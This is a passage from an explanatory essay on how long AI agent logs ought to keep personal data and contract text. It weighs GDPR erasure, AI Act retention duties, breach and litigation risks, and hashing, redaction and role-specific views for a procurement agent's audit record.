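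The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose and to delete it when that purpose ends. People can also ask a company to erase their data under Article 17, but the company may refuse when it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim.

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, and datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes this minimum as a baseline for setting retention periods. The procurement agent's deployer has no such obligation under the Act, so it needs another legal ground to keep personal data in its logs. A general wish to prove things later may not justify keeping all of that data.

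Logs also give attackers a second place to find sensitive data. If an agent opens a settings file that contains a password, a full log will contain the password too, and more people may be able to read the log than the file. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice to secure logs separately for this reason. A breach of the log store could expose documents from every system the agents have used, even if those systems remain secure.

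A company may also have to hand its logs to an opponent in a lawsuit. In 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to produce 20 million de-identified conversations. The risk of having to disclose logs may justify not keeping sensitive text that no likely dispute would need, but it is a poor reason to avoid logs that would show what an agent did wrong. Routine deletion is often lawful, but a company that continues it when it should expect a lawsuit risks penalties for destroying evidence.

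Employees also have reasons to object. The sample entry for the procurement agent names the user m.okafor and gives the time to the second, so thousands of such entries would show when she worked and what she delegated. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can create surveillance concerns and resistance. If workers respond by moving sensitive tasks to tools that keep no log, the official log becomes less complete. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but that duty does not cover the procurement agent either.

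Storage space is the weakest objection to keeping contract text in the logs of an agent like this one. If each contract contains about 150 kilobytes of text, the twelve contracts in a run take up 1.8 megabytes, and 10,000 runs take up 18 gigabytes. If the agent reads one contract at a time and the log stores every request to the model in full, each request repeats all the contracts read so far. The total then grows to about 117 gigabytes, which would still fit on an ordinary laptop.

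### Hashes in place of content

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose registering only a hash of a conversation and keeping the content elsewhere under the deployer's control. This also reduces a conflict between hash chains and erasure. If a chain covers the text of each entry, erasing a contract from entry 7 makes verification fail at that entry. If the entry contains only the contract's hash, the deployer can delete the stored text and the chain will still pass verification.

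The remaining record may be of little use to an auditor. Suppose the supplier replaces contract 7 and both companies delete the old version. The log still contains the hash b71e…40, but nobody can tell from it whether the old contract had a renewal clause. Even if someone later finds a copy, one extra space would stop the hash from matching, so a genuine contract in another format would look like a different document.

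Hashing data doesn't necessarily take it outside privacy law, either. British mobile numbers have nine digits after the initial 07, so there are a billion possibilities. A modern graphics card can hash all of them in about a second and find the one that matches. A long contract is much harder to guess, but a deployer that still has the original can easily link it to its hash.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the identifying details replaced can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the person. A hash may therefore be personal data for the deployer but not for an outside auditor who cannot link it to anyone.

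Mixing a long secret value into the text before hashing makes it impractical to guess the text from the hash. The deployer can later destroy the secret so that nobody can link the hash to a person by testing likely texts. But the auditor then can't match the hash to a genuine copy of the document, which was the only check the hash still offered.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that registering a record shows that an interaction took place at a certain time, even if the hash reveals nothing. An identifier that links records across services can also let those services trace a user's activity. They suggest using a different identifier for each service or encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it. An auditor would then need the list that connects the identifiers, or the key, to match the agent's log with the service's.

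### Redaction, shorter retention and separate views

Redaction removes names, account numbers and other sensitive details but keeps the rest of the text. If the deployer redacted the signatories' names in contract 4, a reviewer could still read the renewal clause but could no longer check a claim about who signed the contract. Automatic redaction might also remove a date or amount that the agent's answer depends on.

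A client who distrusts the deployer also can't tell whether a black bar hides a bank account number or an inconvenient clause. The deployer can reduce this doubt by hashing each passage before redacting it. If a dispute arises, a neutral person can then confirm what a passage said by checking the original against the hash, as long as somebody has kept the original.

Limited retention protects everyone whose data is in the log, but an error may surface only after the log is deleted. Suppose the agent reports in January that contract 7 does not renew, and the deployer deletes the log in July. In November the contract renews and the client receives a bill. The client can show from the contract that the answer was wrong, but nobody can establish whether the agent read only the first 30 pages. For this kind of task, it would be sensible to keep the log until after the next renewal date. The deployer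 could delete unrelated tool results much earlier and keep only the passages behind the answer, but an auditor could then no longer search the rest for contrary evidence.

Role-specific views limit what each reader can see while keeping the record intact. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that every view share an action identifier and lead back to the same source record. A person affected by an agent's action might see only that action, the authority the agent claimed, the responsible organisation and a way to request a correction.

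The drawback of views is that whoever prepares one also chooses what to leave out. A short summary might omit the truncated read of contract 7, and a client would have no reason to ask about it. An auditor therefore needs the right to compare a sample of views with the full record, and the deployer has to keep that record for as long as clients rely on the views.
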